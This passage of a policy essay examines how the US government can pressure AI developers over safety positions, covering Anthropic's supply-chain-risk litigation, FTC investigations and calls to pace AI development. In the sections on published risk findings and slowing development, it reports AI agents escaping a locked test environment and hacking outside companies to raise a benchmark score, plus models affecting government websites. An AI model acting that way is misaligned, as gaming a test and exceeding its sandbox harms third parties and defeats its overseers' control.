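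Lin's ruling lets Anthropic keep working with civilian agencies, but it does not require the Pentagon to buy anything. The government had appealed her March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After one of her decisions, Michael said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right that the designation under the 2018 law still stood, because her rulings did not affect it.

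On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad intent. It also said that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice Congress required.

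The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Democratic presidents appointed most of its active judges, which may also help Anthropic. Granting a rehearing would normally cancel the September ruling, but the designation would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it.

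## Which AI safety positions the government can put pressure on

Anthropic's two limits on military use were unusually easy to punish because they were terms in a government contract. The Pentagon could therefore exclude the company and frighten its other customers within days. Officials have less leverage over other safety positions, such as holding back a model, publishing an alarming test result, asking for stricter laws or letting outsiders inspect a developer's work. They would need different powers to punish each of these.

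| Safety position | Federal power that could punish it | How fast the harm would come | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use restriction | Ending contracts; supply chain risk designation; possibly the Defense Production Act | Hours or days | Weak for the restriction, stronger for publicly defending it |
| Delayed or withheld release | Possibly the Defense Production Act; antitrust law if competitors agree to delay together | Probably months | Fairly strong, since companies have no general duty to sell a product |
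| Published risk finding | Consumer protection investigations | Days for a demand for documents, months or years for a penalty | Strong for honest warnings, weak for evidence of the company's own failures |
| Support for regulation | No direct penalty; lawsuits and funding threats against states that regulate | Months or years | Very strong for the speech, weak for the state laws |
| Outside testing | Investigations of the testers; control of the federal testing centre | Weeks or months | Little beyond the general rule against retaliation |

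### Use restrictions

Hegseth alarmed Anthropic's customers with just a social media post, but the company waited four weeks for its first court order and six months for a full ruling in San Francisco. The gap between harm and remedy is longer for this safety position than for any other.

The law also gives a developer's right to explain a restriction more protection than the restriction itself. The D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic without finding any hostile intent, and CCIA warned that the ruling had turned a law against foreign espionage into a possible means of coercing suppliers. Judge Henderson wrote in her dissent that, under the majority's definition, a company that is able and willing to enforce its restrictions poses "not only a risk but a certainty". Being open about a restriction therefore gives a developer little protection, because announcing that it will enforce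 the restriction gives the government evidence that the developer is a risk.

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, gives the government a less certain power. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Congress has repeatedly widened the law's definition of "national defense", and that officials have already used it to track AI development. But ordering a company to report on a model is much less drastic than ordering it to remove the model's safeguards, which might require its engineers to retrain the model against their will.

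### Delayed and withheld releases

Two developers held back work in the autumn of 2026. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. On 30 November Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on Reuters.

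The administration did not object to either decision. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has agreed with others in the administration that companies shouldn't release unsafe systems. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, went further and told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and to stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

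Officials might be less relaxed about a developer withholding a model they wanted for themselves. According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), companies can give the government a model up to 30 days before its public release, under a voluntary framework that the White House reviewed with four developers in August. If a developer then decided the model was too dangerous to release, officials would already know what it could do. A military or intelligence agency might argue it needed the model for defence, and the dispute would start to resemble the one over Claude.

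For now, a developer that delays a model has more to fear from its competitors, which can take its customers while it waits.

### Published risk findings

A general warning about AI is ordinary protected speech. Anthropic also has a duty to disclose serious risks to its investors. In its leaked prospectus, the company said that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). An official who punished Anthropic for that statement would be punishing the kind of disclosure that securities law exists to encourage.

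Findings about a developer's own failures are harder to protect. On 8 October Anthropic told officials about safety incidents in which its models affected government websites, and it published an account the next evening. Officials were angry because Amodei had met Trump in late September without mentioning the incidents. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes one official as saying, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews.

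The White House's new AI task force, which Trump named the Super Intelligence Force, called Anthropic's use of government systems "fraudulent". It announced that every developer must report such incidents and fix them immediately. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify.

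The evidence that the investigation was punishment for disclosure is weak, though the timing makes it look that way. The FTC had opened it before one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into other companies' systems in July, and the agency was investigating OpenAI as well as Anthropic. An agency has good reason to ask questions when a company's software attacks websites. Officials also complained that Anthropic had disclosed too late, so they were in effect pushing for earlier reports to the government.

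A developer could still conclude that it should write less down. Internal test results and published risk reports help investigators show what a company knew and when. An investigation can itself be unlawful retaliation, as the judge in ABC's case against the FCC found, but a developer whose models had attacked websites would struggle to prove that retaliation was the government's only motive.

Some politicians object to AI executives warning about catastrophe at all. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, wrote to Amodei in October to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Curi found that like-minded lawmakers and White House advisers wanted AI executives to stop talking about catastrophe and build safe products. A senator cannot punish a company with a letter, but the letter may encourage a regulator to do so.

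### Support for regulation

The First Amendment protects a company's right to ask Congress or a state for stricter rules, and even the judges who ruled against Anthropic accepted that its advocacy was protected. Officials can lawfully respond by defeating those rules.

In an executive order of December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state rules. He could not cancel the state laws himself, because only Congress and the courts can do that.

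The order puts pressure on states, not on developers. A state legislator has to weigh an AI safety law against money for rural internet access, much as a university president had to weigh campus policies against research grants. If the state drops the law, a developer that supported it loses only the regulation, and may save money. The order therefore does little to discourage developers from supporting regulation, but it may make their support less useful.

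Officials and their allies can also attack an advocate personally. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Trump's allies began a campaign in September to present Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism". Within days, CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that the two men had dined together, although Trump had rejected the safeguards Amodei wanted. A large company can withstand such attacks if they are the only consequence of supporting regulation. The greater danger is that officials will use an unrelated power to punish the advocacy and give a different reason, as Anthropic accused the Pentagon of doing.

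### Outside testing

The White House supports outside testing in principle. Six companies signed a one-page accord there on 29 September under which outsiders would evaluate their work and an independent board would oversee it, Basu reports. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Anthropic had already promised more than this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that month, Anthropic's chief executive committed it to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

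These arrangements are only as independent as the evaluators. Amodei's example was METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC is investigating METR as well as the developers. Investigators may only want METR's evidence about the companies, but a demand that takes OpenAI's lawyers a few weeks to answer could occupy much of a small evaluator's staff. METR also relies on developers for access to their models, and they may hesitate to grant it if the evaluator's notes could end up with a federal agency.

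The federal testing centre can see classified intelligence that private evaluators cannot, but its staff work for the administration. If a developer relied on the centre's approval, officials would have another decision they could offer in exchange for concessions.

### The comparison with law firms and universities

AI developers depend on federal decisions much as the other institutions did. They need imported chips, which Trump can put tariffs on, and security clearances for classified work. Many of their customers sell to the government, so officials can put pressure on a developer by threatening its customers' contracts, as they did with the law firms.

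Four differences complicate the comparison. The first is that few companies can replace a leading AI developer, so the government loses something valuable when it excludes one. Under the bargaining model set out earlier, this loss should lead the developer to concede less. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos suggests that officials felt the loss.

A customer that cannot easily replace its supplier has more reason to coerce it, as when Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon also found other suppliers. Developers are few enough to have considerable power when they all hold the same position, but a developer that holds it alone has very little.

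Large private revenue helps AI developers resist government pressure. Unlike a research university, which depends on federal money, a developer can lose all its government work and keep growing. It loses this advantage if officials can put pressure on its private customers and suppliers, especially the cloud companies that rent it computing power and also sell to the military. A court ruling that protects those relationships is worth far more to a developer than one that restores a government contract.

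The military's interest in AI developers' products mostly hurts the developers, because it makes the government's security argument more plausible and gives judges a reason to defer to the government. It hurts them much less in disputes over publishing a risk report or supporting a state law, since neither affects a military operation.

Delay also harms AI developers and universities differently. A university that wins after four months can restart most of its research, but an AI model may be out of date by then, and customers who have rebuilt their software around a competitor's model have little reason to switch back.

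### The calls to slow AI development

The most prominent safety position of 2026 was a call to slow AI development. It gained force on 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused model training and that Altman said companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

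A week later, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By 29 July, more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company, in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz).

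Amodei went further on 12 September and argued that developers had to slow down now. He said AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors (recursive self-improvement), which could outrun people's ability to control it. He also feared that within six to twelve months a group of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. The four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

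PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported three days later, however, that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Sacks said that developers should be disciplined through product liability, which lets injured people sue, rather than through a system of government approvals. He also thought that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The White House accord followed two weeks later. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

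On 30 November Amodei outlined a proposed law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require developers to assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, accept embedded evaluators, and wait before using a new model to help build the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should remain free to go further in most areas and that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits. Amodei opposed a general pause.

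Other executives spoke up the same day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass humans, with developers proving that their safeguards work before each new level. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British call for an international agreement on keeping humans in control. Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

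### Independence, self-interest and tolerance

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. He wrote that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building.

The economics behind Sacks's objection is sound. If compliance cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, a developer with revenue of $30 billion would spend about 0.2 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend half. But the start-up would have to pay only if the law covered its models, and Amodei's proposals were for frontier developers. A high threshold for coverage would answer much of the objection, though VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter.

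Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days fits the charge less well, since it would hold back the companies with the best models the most. Those companies gain the most from using their models to build better ones. His views on state laws and lawsuits don't fit well either, because a company seeking protection would normally want a single lenient standard and immunity from lawsuits if it complied.

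Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, is better evidence for Sacks's position. It would have overridden state AI laws, although Anthropic had broadly opposed such overrides, and it defined a catastrophe as an incident that caused at least 50 deaths. Anthropic said it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress set rigorous federal rules, and one of its senior policy officials soon backed away from parts of the bill. Curi reports that this made officials trust the company less. Repeated episodes like this would make a developer less credible when it asks for strict rules.

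Anthropic's voluntary measures suggest that it is sincere, but only up to a point. The company adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, less than a quarter of the shortest period it wants the law to require. Delaying a training run is a sacrifice in a fast-moving business, but Anthropic was evidently unwilling to wait two or three months while its competitors did not. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the measures to hurt the business much, although other news may have affected the price.

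Some safety advocates think the calls are too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. He has less commercial interest in the answer than Amodei or investors in other AI companies. His criticism shows that Amodei's position is moderate within the debate.

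The White House has tolerated most of what the developers did. It did not object to delays, and it endorsed outside evaluators as long as using them was voluntary, so these actions are weak evidence of how a developer would behave under pressure. The developers' demand for binding law is better evidence of independence, because they repeated it after Trump had rejected it. But they made it together and after serious accidents, when silence would have damaged their reputations. Anthropic's refusal in February to drop its limits remains the harder test, because the company acted alone and faced a deadline.

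### Joint commitments

A developer would be less exposed to government pressure if its competitors made the same commitment. Slowing down and use restrictions both present the collective action problem that the law firms faced. A developer that slows down alone, for example, loses customers without making the world much safer. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging their employers to resist the Pentagon's terms, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies reportedly signed agreements with the Pentagon anyway.

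Such a commitment may be illegal. US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a pact to delay new models looks like an agreement to restrict supply. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses developers of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Companies are generally allowed to lobby together for a law, so developers could all ask for a waiting period, but agreeing on one among themselves would be legally risky.

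Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and needed government support. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge an agreement, but it could reserve that assurance as a favour for agreements it liked. The FTC had already warned law firms in January that a shared diversity programme might be collusion. Joint commitments are therefore a poor defence against a hostile administration unless Congress creates an exemption that officials cannot trade for concessions.

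### Duties written into law

A statute could require developers to do what some now do voluntarily. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends laws on incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency about how developers manage the risks of automated AI research. It also recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the federal testing centre. If the law requires companies to publish their findings, a company can tell an angry official that it had no choice, and its competitors have to publish theirs too.

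Several proposals were circulating by June 2026. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in the same week that the White House issued an executive order on AI and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training runs and releases, but an administration could also use that power to extract concessions from developers. An administration that held up a broadcaster's licences could hold up a developer's model, perhaps until the company changed its usage policy or stopped criticising the president. This would be a greater danger than the threat of losing contracts, because a developer can survive without the Pentagon's business but not without permission to release its products.

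Congress could reduce this risk by writing narrow criteria, setting short deadlines and making officials prove their case to a judge before they block a model. Requiring developers to publish information about their models gives officials less discretion than requiring government approval, so it is harder for a vindictive government to abuse, though it also does less to stop a dangerous model.

### Changes to contract law

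Congress could also override the D.C. Circuit's ruling by amending the 2018 procurement law. It could limit the definition of supply chain risk to cases of deception or hostile intent, which would exclude openly stated limits on a product's use. Officials who disliked a limit could then refuse to buy the product, but they could not label the company a supply chain risk. Such a change would fit CCIA's criticism that the ruling weakens companies' freedom to set their own commercial terms.

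The Pentagon can reasonably reply that soldiers who lose a tool during an operation are in equal danger whether the supplier acted from malice or principle. A contract could remove much of that danger by requiring the supplier to keep the product running for a fixed period after a dispute, while the government found a replacement. But that would not satisfy an official who objects to any company limiting how the government uses its products, and a president would have little reason to sign a law that restricted his own administration.

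### Company governance

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. This status helps directors defend a costly safety decision against investors, which matters more now that anyone can buy the company's shares, but it gives them no defence against the government.

Internal rules can also fail when they are most needed. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board can change its own policies too, so officials who cannot defeat a commitment in court may still persuade directors to drop it. Governance is most useful for positions that the government tolerates but that put a company at a disadvantage to competitors, such as delaying a release.

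### Whether companies should set the limits

The case for all these protections assumes that a developer's safety position deserves protecting. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, told Curi that "you cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe". Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, considers Trump foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The developers partly agree. OpenAI says in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that society should make these choices through democratic processes, and Amodei wants Congress to put his proposals into law.

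This argument is strongest when Congress passes a general law, because legislators debate it in public, it applies to every company, and voters can punish those who passed it. It is much weaker when one official sets a private deadline for one supplier. When Hegseth did so, Congress had mostly left open whether AI companies must support mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Hegseth could claim authority from an elected president, but so could the officials who told Columbia how to run its Middle East programmes.

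When an elected government forbids a company to release a dangerous model, it stops the company from imposing a risk on the public, which is ordinary regulation. But democracies usually force a company to help with something it considers dangerous only in emergencies. Someone can therefore consistently think that Congress should be able to stop Anthropic from releasing a model and that the Pentagon should not be able to punish Anthropic for declining to supply one.

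A safety position is harder to defend when it harms people who have no say in it. If a developer's refusal left soldiers with worse equipment, or a few companies agreed to withhold a model that could speed up medical research, private executives would be making a serious decision for the public. A developer can partly address this objection by stating its limits in advance, applying them equally to all customers and helping those who object to go elsewhere. It would still be asking the public to trust its judgement until Congress acts.
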